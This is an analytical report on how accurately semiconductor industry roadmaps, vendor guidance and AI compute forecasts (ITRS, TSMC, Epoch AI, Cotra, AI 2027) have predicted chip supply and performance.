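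The company's revenue forecasts show a similar pattern. In July 2023 TSMC said AI processors made up about 6% of its revenue and would reach a low-teens percentage in five years. They passed that level in 2024, when their share was in the mid-teens. In January 2025 TSMC forecast that AI accelerator revenue would double that year, according to Longport's *TSMC*, a summary of the earnings call. TSMC later put the 2025 share in the high teens. Combined with growth in total revenue, that implies AI accelerator revenue rose about 65%.

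This shortfall may partly reflect what TSMC counts as AI revenue. Epoch estimates that the four large designers' spending on logic wafers and packaging did double, from $7.1 billion in 2024 to $15.3 billion in 2025. Neither figure translates directly into computing power, which rose 2.6-fold, because each B200 die is faster than an H100 die.

Micron raised its figure for the 2025 HBM market twice in six months, from $25 billion to $30 billion in December 2024 and $35 billion in March 2025. The last figure was right, but Micron gave it when the year was already under way. Its projection for 2028 rose more, from $64 billion in December 2024 to $100 billion a year later. These projections are in dollars, so higher prices can make them come true without any additional memory. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, $35 billion buys 1.8 to 3.5 billion gigabytes.

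SK hynix gave forecasters more useful information about supply in May 2024, when it said it had sold all the HBM it would make that year and almost all of its 2025 output. They could have concluded from this that accelerator makers would have trouble getting more memory in 2025, however much packaging TSMC added.

### Firm orders and distant plans

Nvidia's quarterly guidance is accurate largely because the chips are already partly made when the company publishes it, about four weeks into the quarter it covers. Epoch assumes that a logic wafer leaves the factory about ten weeks before Nvidia sells the finished accelerator, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Most of the silicon for a quarter's sales is therefore complete before the quarter begins. Actual revenue exceeded the guidance in all ten quarters compared, typically by 7 or 8%. The largest gap was 23%, in mid-2023,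 at the start of the AI boom.

Orders can support somewhat longer projections. In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia could foresee $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 through the end of 2026. Its data centre revenue was $131 billion in the nine months to October 2025 and $108 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If revenue rose steadily between those dates, the total by October 2026 was about $475 billion, including some older chips, so Nvidia will probably pass $500 billion slightly early. That is impressive accuracy for a 14-month projection, although revenue is again a poor guide to the number of chips.

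Equipment orders indicate roughly how far ahead forecasters can project packaging capacity. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, so tools that TSMC ordered in July 2026 would add capacity from about spring 2027. A projection for the next two or three quarters can start from equipment already installed or on order, but later capacity depends on decisions that TSMC can still change.

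The 200,000 wafers a month in Chen's title come from market talk, and in July equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up the orders. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a translated trade report, puts capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and TSMC's plan for 2028 at 260,000. Even the 2026 figure is 18% above the top of the range that Epoch used for the same date, and 44% above the bottom. The 2028 figure is best treated as a statement of intent, since TSMC's May 2024 plan was also official and was wrong by a factor of almost two after 19 months.

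TSMC is still revising its own planning numbers. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, said in September 2026 that estimates of the equipment it needs had nearly doubled within two quarters, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Expansion Fails to Meet AI Demand* (2026). In January 2025 the company expected AI accelerator revenue to grow by 40 to 45% a year from 2024 to 2029. A year later it raised that forecast to between 55 and 60%, which increases the implied revenue for 2029 by at least 40%.

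### What limits supply in late 2026

Memory is probably the tightest constraint on chip output, but almost every other input is short too. Epoch's estimates of how much of each input the four large designers used show how the limit moved:

| Share used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 98% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 97% |

AI chips used only about 10% of advanced logic in 2025. Epoch's publications differ slightly on these shares, and one puts the 2025 figures at over 90% of CoWoS and about 12% of logic, but they all rank the inputs in the same order. AI chip designers could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers. They had no comparable group of customers to outbid for HBM, because AI chips already used nearly all of it.

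In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026), Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious limit as Nvidia moved to 3 nm. The warning about logic proved right within four months. By September, TSMC's 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity was all in short supply, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026).

Sources disagree about whether packaging capacity is still short. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from an advisory firm's newsletter, techsoda, argues that packaging capacity is catching up and that the limit in 2026 is who gets HBM. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July. He was answering a question about competition from Intel's packaging, which gave him a reason to stress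 demand for TSMC's. Both can be true, because TSMC can fill every CoWoS line it has while a memory shortage stops customers from using many more.

Earlier projections included some of these limits but were poor guides to when they would end. In July 2023 TSMC expected the packaging shortage to ease towards the end of 2024, but in Epoch's data the shortage was at its worst then. SK hynix's statement of May 2024 pointed to memory as a limit about a year before it became the main one. Smaller parts got much less attention. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* listed optical components and printed circuit boards among the constraints on Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. Epoch's component estimates leave out optical components and include circuit boards only in a fixed allowance per chip for minor parts.

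Each gigabyte of scarce HBM will support 3.5 times as many H100-equivalents in Nvidia's Rubin as in the B300, because Rubin has the same 288 gigabytes but 3.5 times the 8-bit speed. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin revenue by the end of July 2026, so Epoch's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year doesn't yet include this increase. Extending that rate could therefore produce too low a forecast for 2027, even if the projection of memory supply is correct. Tasks limited by memory bandwidth will gain less, because Rubin's bandwidth has grown by less than its arithmetic speed.

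## Which way do the errors lean, and why?

Consensus roadmaps have erred towards both pessimism and optimism. The editions of the 1990s projected that feature sizes would shrink more slowly than they did, while those of 2001 to 2005 projected that clock rates would rise far faster than they did. Clock-rate projections alone have missed in both directions. According to Hassan Khan's study of the industry's research institutions, *Scaling Moore's Wall* (2017), the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), an industry consortium that funds university research, projected in 1989 that processors would reach 200 MHz in about 2001. Intel was selling 2 GHz processors that year, so the projection was ten times too low. The ITRS's 2001 projection for 2016 was almost seven times too high.

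Most of these projections extended a past rate of progress, so they were too low when the industry sped up and too high when it hit a physical limit. The contributors also had reasons to keep projecting the old rate that had little to do with whether it would continue.

### Business targets and cautious engineers

The 2001 ITRS committee based its headline tables partly on an economic strategy of maintaining the historical rate of advance, and described them as a "top-down business incentive" to balance the working groups' tendency to become conservative. The premise, which dated from 1992, was that cost per function would keep falling by about 25% a year and that this would help the chip market grow by about 17% a year. Worldwide chip sales rose from about $139 billion in 2001 to $339 billion in 2016, or 6% a year.

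If the incentive worked as described, the headline tables should be more optimistic than the working groups' chapters. For cooling, the tables were more optimistic than the System Drivers chapter by a factor of almost two.

But pressure to stay on the trend sometimes improved the forecast. Feature sizes shrank faster than the trend in the late 1990s, so following the experts who doubted the trend in 1994 would have made the projections less accurate.

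A more ambitious target was even more accurate. In 1991, a group convened by the White House published a roadmap called MicroTech 2000, which aimed for a 0.12 µm manufacturing process by 2000. Khan reports that many in the industry thought its goals unachievable and too expensive. The 1992 consensus roadmap put 0.12 µm in 2004. Chipmakers reached 0.13 µm in 2001, so MicroTech 2000 was too early by a little over a year and the consensus was too late by almost three.

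Top-down pressure also can't fully explain the clock-rate error, because a working group built the model behind it.

### The zero-growth model of 2007

Kahng, who co-chaired that working group, gives a rare account of how its members chose a growth rate. When they revised the clock model in 2007, real products' clock rates were "already visibly flattening". They still chose 8% a year because they felt that a model with no growth "would stall device and circuit innovation needed by other semiconductor products".

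Growth of 8% would have pushed chips past their power limit, so the group also assumed that the share of a chip's gates switching in each cycle would fall by 5% a year. Kahng calls this reduction "magic". Power is proportional to that share, so the assumption cuts projected power by 37% after nine years and 54% after fifteen. Without it, the processor projected for 2016 would have used about 1.6 times as much power.

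Designers had ways to reduce switching, such as stopping the clock in idle circuits, so some decline was plausible. But the group needed the 5% decline to keep power flat, and Kahng doesn't describe any separate estimate of what designers could achieve.

Choosing 8% annual growth over zero growth made little difference to the size of the error in 2016. Starting from the 3.0 GHz of Intel's desktop processors in 2007, 8% growth gives 6.0 GHz in 2016, which is too high by a factor of 1.4, while zero growth gives 3.0 GHz, which is too low by the same factor. The group's reason for rejecting zero growth is a bigger problem for forecasters. It was concerned about the likely effect on other engineers, and a number chosen that way can be wrong by any amount.

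The contributors also knew that the roadmap influenced research budgets. Kahng writes that it directly informs the priorities of government funding agencies and industry consortia, and that the group's work often includes advocacy for chip-design software and academic research. One result was a model of design costs, which put the cost of designing a portable consumer chip in 2011 at $25.7 million, compared with $7.7 billion without the improvements in design technology since 1993. That 300-fold saving may be a fair estimate, but it was made by people in the field credited with the saving.

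### Breakthroughs that stayed a few years away

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives a simpler explanation for optimistic projections, which is that contributors overlooked important limits and assumed solutions "long before they were developed and validated". One of its examples is a separate 2004 roadmap for quantum computing, which forecast 50 physical qubits by 2012. IBM announced a processor of that size in late 2017.

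Some roadmap contributors stated this assumption explicitly. Kahng's slides (2002) compare the 2001 clock model with an earlier scenario labelled "w/o Innovation". In the scenario with innovation, clock rates doubled every two years.

DRAM is the clearest example of how much one assumed breakthrough can change a projection. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* lists the cell sizes projected in eight editions. In some editions, manufacturers were expected to switch from the 6F² cell to the smaller 4F² cell, which makes the projected size drop by 40% or more between neighbouring columns.

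| Edition | Cell size projected for 2017 (µm²) | Apparent date of the switch to 4F² |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.0025 | none |
| 2005 | 0.0024 | none |
| 2007 | 0.0024 | none |
| 2009 | 0.0013 | 2011 |
| 2011 | 0.0013 | 2013 |
| 2013 | 0.0016 | 2016 |
| 2017 (IRDS) | 0.00265 | 2021 |

The 2017 edition's figure for 2017 is a reasonable measure of the outcome because it is close to the 0.0026 µm² of Samsung's 2016 chip. Forecasts in editions published 10 to 14 years earlier were within 10% of that figure, but those in editions published four to eight years earlier were 40–50% too small.

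It would have been a mistake here to rely on the newest edition, as forecasters normally would. Kyu links the faster pace of the 2007 and 2009 targets to a breakthrough, but the largest change came from bringing back the 4F² cell. From 2009 on, each edition listed put that cell two to four years away, and manufacturers still don't make it in volume. When a new edition is suddenly more optimistic than the last, forecasters should check whether the change depends on one method that nobody has yet put into production.

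### Targets as dates to beat

Publishing a target date can also make it too conservative. If every chipmaker plans to reach a feature size in 2004, a company gains an advantage only by getting there sooner. Chipmakers treated the roadmap's dates as dates to beat, and successive editions had to bring them forward.

This explains why the 1990s editions were too slow, although ordinary competition may explain it just as well. Khan attributes the acceleration to the race to sell the fastest processor for personal computers. Chipmakers made chips faster partly by lowering voltage less than Dennard scaling called for, which also made them hotter.

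The same race therefore probably contributed to errors in both directions. It made the 1990s projections too low, and it used up much of the power margin needed to reach the clock rates projected in 2001.

Racing to beat published dates didn't generally make technologies arrive early, since many technologies with published dates, such as FinFETs and EUV lithography, were late. Chipmakers could bring forward a generation that relied on improving existing equipment, but extra effort did much less to speed up EUV, whose light source wasn't powerful enough yet.

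### Workarounds and changing definitions

Some targets lapsed because the industry found another way to get the same benefit, as with 157 nm lithography and 450 mm wafers. Extra processor cores partly replaced higher clock rates. Intel's Core i7-6950X of 2016 had ten cores with a base clock of 3.0 GHz, which together completed about as many cycles per second as one core at the projected 28.8 GHz. The missed target hardly mattered for a program that splits evenly across ten cores, but the extra cores did not speed up a program that runs on only one.

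Workarounds tend to make roadmaps too optimistic about when methods will arrive, because a method can be only a few years early but can be very late or never arrive. Workarounds have less effect on the accuracy of projected outcomes such as half-pitch. A forecaster who models output from a planned method, such as a larger wafer, will therefore tend to overestimate output. But a forecaster who counts cancelled methods as lost progress will underestimate it.

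Changing definitions mostly makes errors harder to see. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* describes how the contributors split one category of chip into three in 2007 and dropped some categories in 2013, including one for processors in handheld devices and small servers. The organisers later refocused the whole document on applications such as smartphones because the existing method could not "capture the entire evolution" of the industry, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Digest. Most of these changes followed real changes in the market, but each one left some older projections with no later ones to compare them with.

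Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's Law likewise looked accurate for so long because people kept revising it. Moore predicted a doubling every year in 1965 and every two years in 1975, and later writers applied the "law" to processor speed. Moore's 1975 graph included no chips from 1965 to 1968 because none came close to the complexity that manufacturing allowed. When Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph for a wider audience, his version omitted this explanation, which made progress look smoother than it had been.

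### Fewer firms, less information

The number of companies with leading-edge factories fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015, according to VLSI Research figures that Khan cites. SEMATECH and the SRC last supported the roadmap's 2013 edition, and the Semiconductor Industry Association ended its sponsorship after the 2015 edition. By then each leading company had a secret internal roadmap and little reason to compare it with its rivals' plans, according to Semiconductor Digest.

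In 2013, Kahng described how leading companies increasingly opted out of the roadmap and wouldn't share competitive data. As a result, students at the University of California, San Diego "predicted" chip designs that companies had already developed, and students at Purdue University did the same for transistors. Kahng feared a "vicious cycle" in which a less useful roadmap would attract fewer participants and become even less useful.

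The timing of the errors doesn't fit this explanation well. The worst projections of clock rate date from 2001 to 2005, when hundreds of experts took part and many more companies were at the leading edge. By 2011, with fewer resources, the contributors had cut projected clock growth to about 4% a year, which proved nearly right. They could see from products on sale that clock rates had stalled, so they didn't need secret data.

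Secrecy probably matters more for technology that isn't on sale yet. In 2009, Samsung and SK hynix must have known better than any outsider whether 4F² memory was two years away. The ITRS committee had four Korean members in 2007, but their employers may not have let them share what they knew.

### Do roadmaps fulfil themselves?

A roadmap could make its own projections come true by coordinating suppliers. A company that makes lithography machines has to start developing a new machine years before customers need it, and the company will hesitate unless it expects many orders at about the same time. A date agreed by the whole industry gives it some assurance that those orders will come.

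*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes Moore's Law as a tool that Gordon Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and outcompete rivals. Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law heavily and helped establish the national and international roadmaps.

There is good evidence that the planning changed what people worked on. Planners at the early SEMATECH workshops concluded that chips with more than two layers of metal wiring would need flat insulation between the layers. Spencer and Seidel report that this led SEMATECH to focus on chemical-mechanical planarization, which polishes the wafer flat and is now standard. Khan adds that the SRC reorganised its research to match the chapters of the 1994 roadmap, and that academics often cited problems from it in their funding applications.

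It is much harder to show that the roadmaps made chips improve faster. Using data on 43 DRAM chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, Mollick found that density doubled about every 26 months. Most of that period came before the first national roadmap of 1992. Mollick thinks foreign competition played a critical role in maintaining the pace. Moore also had inside knowledge, since the last point on his 1965 graph was a product his employer had not yet released. He later said of his 1975 prediction, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it".

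The roadmaps' own record is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. If publishing a date caused the outcome, chip generations in the 1990s should have arrived on the published dates, but they came up to four years early. The 450 mm wafer failed even though it had a published date and a joint programme backed by the largest chipmakers.

Kyu set out to study whether the roadmaps had an effect and found that researchers had barely examined the question. Kyu credits the roadmaps with keeping the industry on Moore's Law for almost 25 years, but concludes that they worked more like advice from expert consultants than a company's plan, because they left out market behaviour and didn't say who would carry out the research.

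Coordination probably did more to steady progress than to speed it up. Shrinking the half-pitch requires many suppliers to be ready at the same time, and half-pitch stayed within about three years of the 2001 schedule for fifteen years. Heat limited clock rates, and agreement among suppliers did nothing to change that. The evidence for coordination's effect is weak because nobody can observe the same industry without a roadmap.

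### Vendors' incentives

The 2007 ITRS states on its title page that it is "without regard to any commercial considerations pertaining to individual products or equipment". Vendors publish their roadmaps for commercial reasons, and the direction of the errors depends on the audience.

A chipmaker that wants customers to design products for a future process has a reason to announce the earliest date it can defend. None of the eleven processes scored earlier in this report arrived before its announced window. But investors punish companies for missing their guidance, so companies tend to set it below what they expect to deliver. Nvidia's revenue, for example, has regularly beaten its guidance. A company can therefore be too optimistic about a chip's release date even while it underestimates the chip's sales.

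Vendors also find out sooner when they are wrong. A customer waiting for a chip notices a delay within months, and the company usually has to give a new date. A volunteer who contributes to a fifteen-year projection has no customer waiting for it and has often changed jobs by the time anyone can check it.

### The case for judging roadmaps as planning tools

The best defence of the ITRS is that its contributors weren't mainly trying to predict the future. The 2001 edition gives its purpose as identifying technological barriers and when the industry would probably reach them. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* reports that Bob Doering of the roadmap committee made the same point in 2005, saying the primary objective was to put the main challenges of the next fifteen years "in the spotlight for industry consideration".

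If a roadmap is judged by whether it prompts useful research, it can succeed even when its forecast is wrong. For example, experts might warn that known solutions will run out in 2003, and the warning might prompt research that lets chipmakers continue past that date.

Ambitious dates also make sense for planning because research takes so long. Kyu finds that the industry typically needed 12 to 15 years to find a breakthrough and prepare it for mass production. Setting a target too early wastes some research money, but setting it too late means the solution won't be ready when chipmakers need it, which may hold up the whole industry.

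For example, the first DRAM cell size with no known solution in 2001 was 0.0041 µm², projected for 2013. Kyu considers that barrier cleared by 2013, though the 2013 edition's figures put it a year later. Either way, the contributors identified the problem about twelve years ahead, and the industry solved it nearly on time. Even the notorious clock-rate projection came with a warning about power in another chapter.

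The defence is weaker where the roadmap made an obstacle less visible. Khan notes that the 1994 edition raised concerns about the physical limits of transistors in a section titled "Needs Not Addressed", and that the 1997 edition barely mentioned them. Likewise, the 2005 edition made an optimistic assumption about cooling, so anyone using it to decide where to spend research money would have underestimated the power problem chipmakers already had.

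Inflated targets also made work harder for the engineers who tried to meet them. While the roadmap called for clock rates to rise 17% a year, the group responsible for transistors had to aim for the same rate, which made leakage harder to control. Kahng reports that the slower clock growth adopted in 2007 allowed that group to relax its target to 13% a year. By 2011 its members had found that even 13% was incompatible with the limits on leakage.

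## How do AI compute forecasts use industry projections, and how have they done?

Forecasts built on supply data have been fairly accurate so far. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, companies had bought about 20 million by then and were running about 16 million.

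Long-range forecasts based on transistors and their limits have been less useful. Transistor density grew more slowly than some forecasters expected, but AI performance kept growing quickly because of lower-precision arithmetic, larger packages and much higher spending.

In forecasts for the next two or three years, the main unknown is how many chips factories can make, because chip designs are mostly settled. No factory has production plans for 2040, so forecasts that far ahead have to assume a rate of improvement and a point at which it stops.

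### A price trend with a distant limit

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. Cotra estimated how many operations the training would take and how many a dollar would buy in each future year, assuming that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years (32% growth a year).

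That rate doesn't seem to come from a roadmap. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) describes Cotra's reasoning as a combination of transistor scaling, specialised hardware and economic efficiency, and doesn't mention a roadmap. The rate also doesn't match the cost table in the 2001 ITRS, where the cost of a transistor halves every two years.

Cotra also assumed that compute per dollar would level off at roughly a million times its 2020 value. At one doubling every 2.5 years, that would take 50 years, so the limit has almost no effect on a forecast for the 2030s or 2040s.

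Cotra's assumed growth rate has been slightly too high at constant precision. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, calculate that Nvidia's H100 performs 2.1 times as many operations per dollar as its A100, which came out about three years earlier. That is growth of about 27% a year. At that pace, operations per dollar would rise 4.2-fold in six years instead of the 5.3-fold Cotra assumed, and would reach 5.3-fold about a year late.

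Developers who also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gained twice as much, about 4.2-fold in three years, so Cotra's rate was too low for them. Neither error matters much to the overall forecast, because Cotra's estimates of how many operations the training would need ranged over more than ten orders of magnitude.

### A density forecast from the IRDS

The IRDS had a more direct role in a forecast published online in late 2021, which was written to rebut the view that the end of Moore's Law would soon stop AI from scaling. Based on the roadmap, it projected that transistors would keep shrinking until about 2028 and reach a density of roughly a billion per square millimetre. Nvidia's GPUs had about 50 million per square millimetre at the time, which left room for a 20-fold increase.

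Smaller transistors would have supplied only part of that increase. Apple's phone chips on TSMC's N5 process already had 134 million transistors per square millimetre, according to the table in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The 20-fold increase therefore required the densest chips to become about 7.5 times as dense, and GPUs to close a 2.7-fold density gap with phone chips.

Neither has happened so far. The densest chips on sale are only about 35% denser than those of the N5 generation. Nvidia still uses processes that are several years old, so its GPUs haven't caught up with phone chips in density. If Rubin's two dies are each close to the maximum printable size, it has about 200 million transistors per square millimetre, four times the 2021 figure. Reaching a billion by 2028 would take another fivefold increase in two years, which is very unlikely. The IRDS has since delayed its projected 8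 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033.

Reviewing the 2021 forecast four years later, the author found that density had fallen below trend and regretted not seeing how much the stall in SRAM would matter. The forecast had also suggested that one of many new kinds of memory would replace DRAM. There has been little news of most of them since, while ordinary DRAM has improved slightly faster than the author expected. The author concluded that having ten candidates had helped less than it seemed, because such new technologies so rarely succeed.

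The broader argument, that AI computing had plenty of room to grow, has held up much better than the density figure. From the A100 of 2020 to Rubin, density roughly tripled while peak 8-bit speed per package rose 28-fold. The author also argued that buyers could spend far more, using a $10 billion training project as an example. Epoch AI reports that annual AI capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion.

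### A performance ceiling set by transistor size

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to calculate where GPU performance would stop improving. Their model in *Predicting GPU Performance* has two parts. One relates a chip's performance to its features, and the other projects those features until they reach a physical limit:

P(t) = α × F(t) + ε(t)

F(t) = max(βt, F_max) + u(t)

Here P is the logarithm of peak speed at time t, F stands for the chip's features, and ε and u are error terms. The coefficients α and β come from past data, and F_max is the limit. For transistor size, which falls over time, "max" picks the larger of the trend and the smallest possible size. For a feature that grows, the limit has to work the other way round, as a cap. Combining the two parts gives the forecast:

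predicted P(t) = α × max(βt, F_max)

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted the model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They started with 21 possible features and kept two, process size and the number of cores. They set the hard limit on process size at 0.7 nm, roughly the scale of a silicon atom, and put most of the probability on limits below 3 nm. They also set a minimum number of transistors per core. The lowest number in their data was 600,000, and the lowest for GPUs used in machine learning was about 2.4 million.

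They then ran 1,000 simulations with different limits and growth rates. In each one, progress slows when transistors stop shrinking, and stops when designers can't fit in any more cores. The median dates for these two events are 2030 and 2033. Epoch AI summarises the result as a plateau of 100 to 1,000 teraflops, starting between 2027 and 2035.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu support their forecast with a quote from the 2022 edition of the IRDS, "ground rule scaling is expected to slow down and saturate around 2028". Ground rules are the minimum dimensions and spacings that chip designers can use. The model doesn't take 2028 as an input, so later delays in the roadmap don't change its results.

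The limit on transistor size matters much more, but it is unclear what that limit means. "Process size" in the data is the number in the node's name. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu checked that this number had tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor in the past, but the names have kept shrinking faster than the pitches. The number can fall below the size of an atom, as it does in imec's planned "0.3nm" node, even though no part of the transistor is that small. The model would therefore place the end of progress at the wrong point on the scale of node names.

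It is too early to judge the predicted plateau, but the lower end of its range was too low. Nvidia's RTX 5090 reached about 105 teraflops at 32-bit precision in January 2025, two years before the earliest date for the plateau. The upper end is still plausible. From the RTX 4090 to the 5090, 32-bit speed grew only about 11% a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly 300 teraflops in 2035.

For AI, the plateau was out of date when the model appeared, because it covers 32-bit arithmetic and excludes matrix circuits. Nvidia's H100, introduced that year, performs 1,979 teraflops at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That is twice the upper end of the plateau, and Rubin reaches more than 17 times the upper end. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also left out stacking chips in three dimensions. They argued that larger dies would raise the final performance only slightly,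 but joining two dies in one package has since doubled the silicon in a leading accelerator.

They convert the plateau into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming that a GPU lasts three years, but this figure seems to be operations per GPU. Three years is about 95 million seconds, so a GPU running at 100 to 1,000 teraflops performs about 10²² to 10²³ operations in that time. If so, using the published figure in a cost forecast would overstate operations per dollar by a factor of 2,000 for a GPU that costs $2,000.

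### Long development times as an argument for pessimism

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a semiconductor physicist working at OpenAI, used industry evidence to argue for slow progress. They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They got this figure by multiplying ten probabilities, including a 16% chance that running such an AI would cost less than $25 an hour.

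Three kinds of industry evidence support the 16%:

- **Development times.** Six advances in transistors and lithography took between 12 and about 40 years to get from the first prototype to volume production.
- **Manufacturers' forecasts.** TSMC expected density to rise 30% with N3E and a little over 10% with N2, after gains of 74% or more for each of the three generations before.
- **Recent accelerators.** Extending the trend in operations per dollar for 15 years gives a gain of about 38-fold.

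Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the development times to rule out surprises. If a new kind of transistor takes decades to reach factories, anything in mass production by 2043 must already exist in a laboratory. They put the chance of a replacement for the silicon transistor arriving by then at under 1%. They say they chose the first six advances that came to mind, so the sample isn't systematic. But the long development times fit the record of the 2001 ITRS, which projected new manufacturing methods that mostly arrived late or not at all.

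Their density forecasts have also been accurate, because they used figures close to the gains for whole chips instead of TSMC's larger claims for logic alone.

The argument is weaker for chip design, which can change within one generation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognised this and named design as the area with the most room for improvement. They noted that operations per transistor per clock cycle had risen about 50% from the A100 to the H100, but expected such gains to slow. From the H100 to Rubin, operations per transistor didn't rise at 16-bit precision, but doubled at 8-bit precision in under four years.

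They also wrote that chipmakers sometimes miss their plans but never unexpectedly beat them. That was wrong about capacity, since TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025 was nearly twice what its May 2024 plan implied.

Even large errors in the hardware forecast would barely change the conclusion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 50% chance to a tenfold improvement in computing cost, 40% to a hundredfold improvement, and 10% in total to anything better or worse. They also spread probability evenly over how much computation human-level AI would need, from a hundred-thousandth of a human brain's to more than ten thousand times as much, and combined the two estimates. The next table shows their result recalculated for single values of the hardware improvement.

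| Improvement in computing cost | Chance of AI under $25 an hour | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| Their mixture | 16% | 0.4% |
| 10× for certain | 10% | 0.25% |
| 100× for certain | 20% | 0.5% |
| 1,000× for certain | 30% | 0.75% |
| Any amount that guarantees the cost | 100% | 2.5% |

A tenfold change in the hardware assumption changes the probability in the cost step by 10 percentage points and the overall probability by about a quarter of a percentage point. The overall probability is low mostly because of the uncertainty about how much computation AI needs and the nine other probabilities. Critics who argue about transistors are therefore disputing one of the forecast's less important inputs.

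### Chip supply and training runs to 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study of whether AI developers could keep increasing the size of their largest training runs until 2030. It covered four possible limits: power, chips, data and the time signals take to travel through a very large system. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as the run that produced GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

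The industry projections in this study are manufacturers' plans to expand advanced packaging and HBM production. Epoch combined these with expected improvements in chip efficiency to estimate that developers could have about 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, with a range of 20 to 400 million. The range is wide because a small difference in annual growth compounds over six years. At the low end, there would be too few chips for a run of the projected size.

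Quarterly sales of computing power have since grown about 2.5-fold a year, fast enough to make the middle estimate plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise states that chip production could allow training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, more than the 10,000 times that current growth in training requires.

The largest training runs have grown more slowly than the chip supply. The largest that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4's run. Reaching 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2030 would take another 400-fold increase, or about 4.5-fold a year from now. That is possible, since training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but it leaves little time for another pause. Companies rarely disclose training compute, and some may have done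 larger runs in secret.

Power supply also needs to grow considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 had about 1.1 gigawatts. However, according to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the largest sites are growing faster than global chip supply.

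### The AI 2027 forecast

The *AI 2027* scenario describes how AI might advance to superhuman ability by the end of 2027. For its compute forecast, Romeo Dean split annual growth in AI computing power into two factors:

growth = chip efficiency × chip output = 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25

Dean took the growth in chip efficiency, or speed per unit area of silicon, from a historical trend measured by Epoch AI. Dean used industry projections in estimating chip output, the total area of AI chips produced.

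TSMC had announced it would expand packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK hynix expected demand for HBM to grow at the same rate. Dean thought both figures were too low, because each kind of capacity had grown about 2.5-fold in 2024, and raised them to 2-fold. Dean then divided by 1.2 to allow for lower yields, taller memory stacks and other manufacturing difficulties, which gave about 1.65, close to the companies' original 1.6.

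| | Dean's forecast (April 2025) | Outcome or later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| Growth in yearly output, 2024 to 2025 | 2.2× | 2.6× |
| AI computing power, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million sold, if the trend holds |
| AI data centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion |
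| Rubin's 16-bit speed | 6 petaflops | 4 petaflops |

The 53 million figure starts from the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, including 4.5 million in the last quarter, and assumes that quarterly sales have since grown 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, total sales will pass 100 million, Dean's figure for December 2027, in about September of that year. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant. Dean's definition of available computing power also falls somewhere between chips sold and chips running.

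Dean's forecast of total output was too low mainly because Dean divided the original factor of 2 for growth in chip area by 1.2 to allow for manufacturing difficulty. A B200 does about 1.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per square millimetre as an H100. Even if every buyer had switched from the H100 to the B200 in 2025, chip area must have doubled to raise total output 2.6-fold, so the original factor was right.

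Dean was right that packaging and HBM would limit supply in 2025, but expected logic wafers to become a limit only after 2027. TSMC's 3 nm capacity was already short by September 2026.

The Rubin forecast shows how a foundry's claim can cause an error. Dean expected Rubin to be about 2.4 times as fast as the B200 at 16-bit precision. The main factors were 1.2 from larger dies, 1.7 from the move to N3 and 1.1 from other improvements. The 1.7 matches TSMC's advertised gain in logic density, but the density of whole chips rose by a factor of only about 1.3. Substituting 1.3 gives a speed-up of 1.7, close to the actual 1.6.

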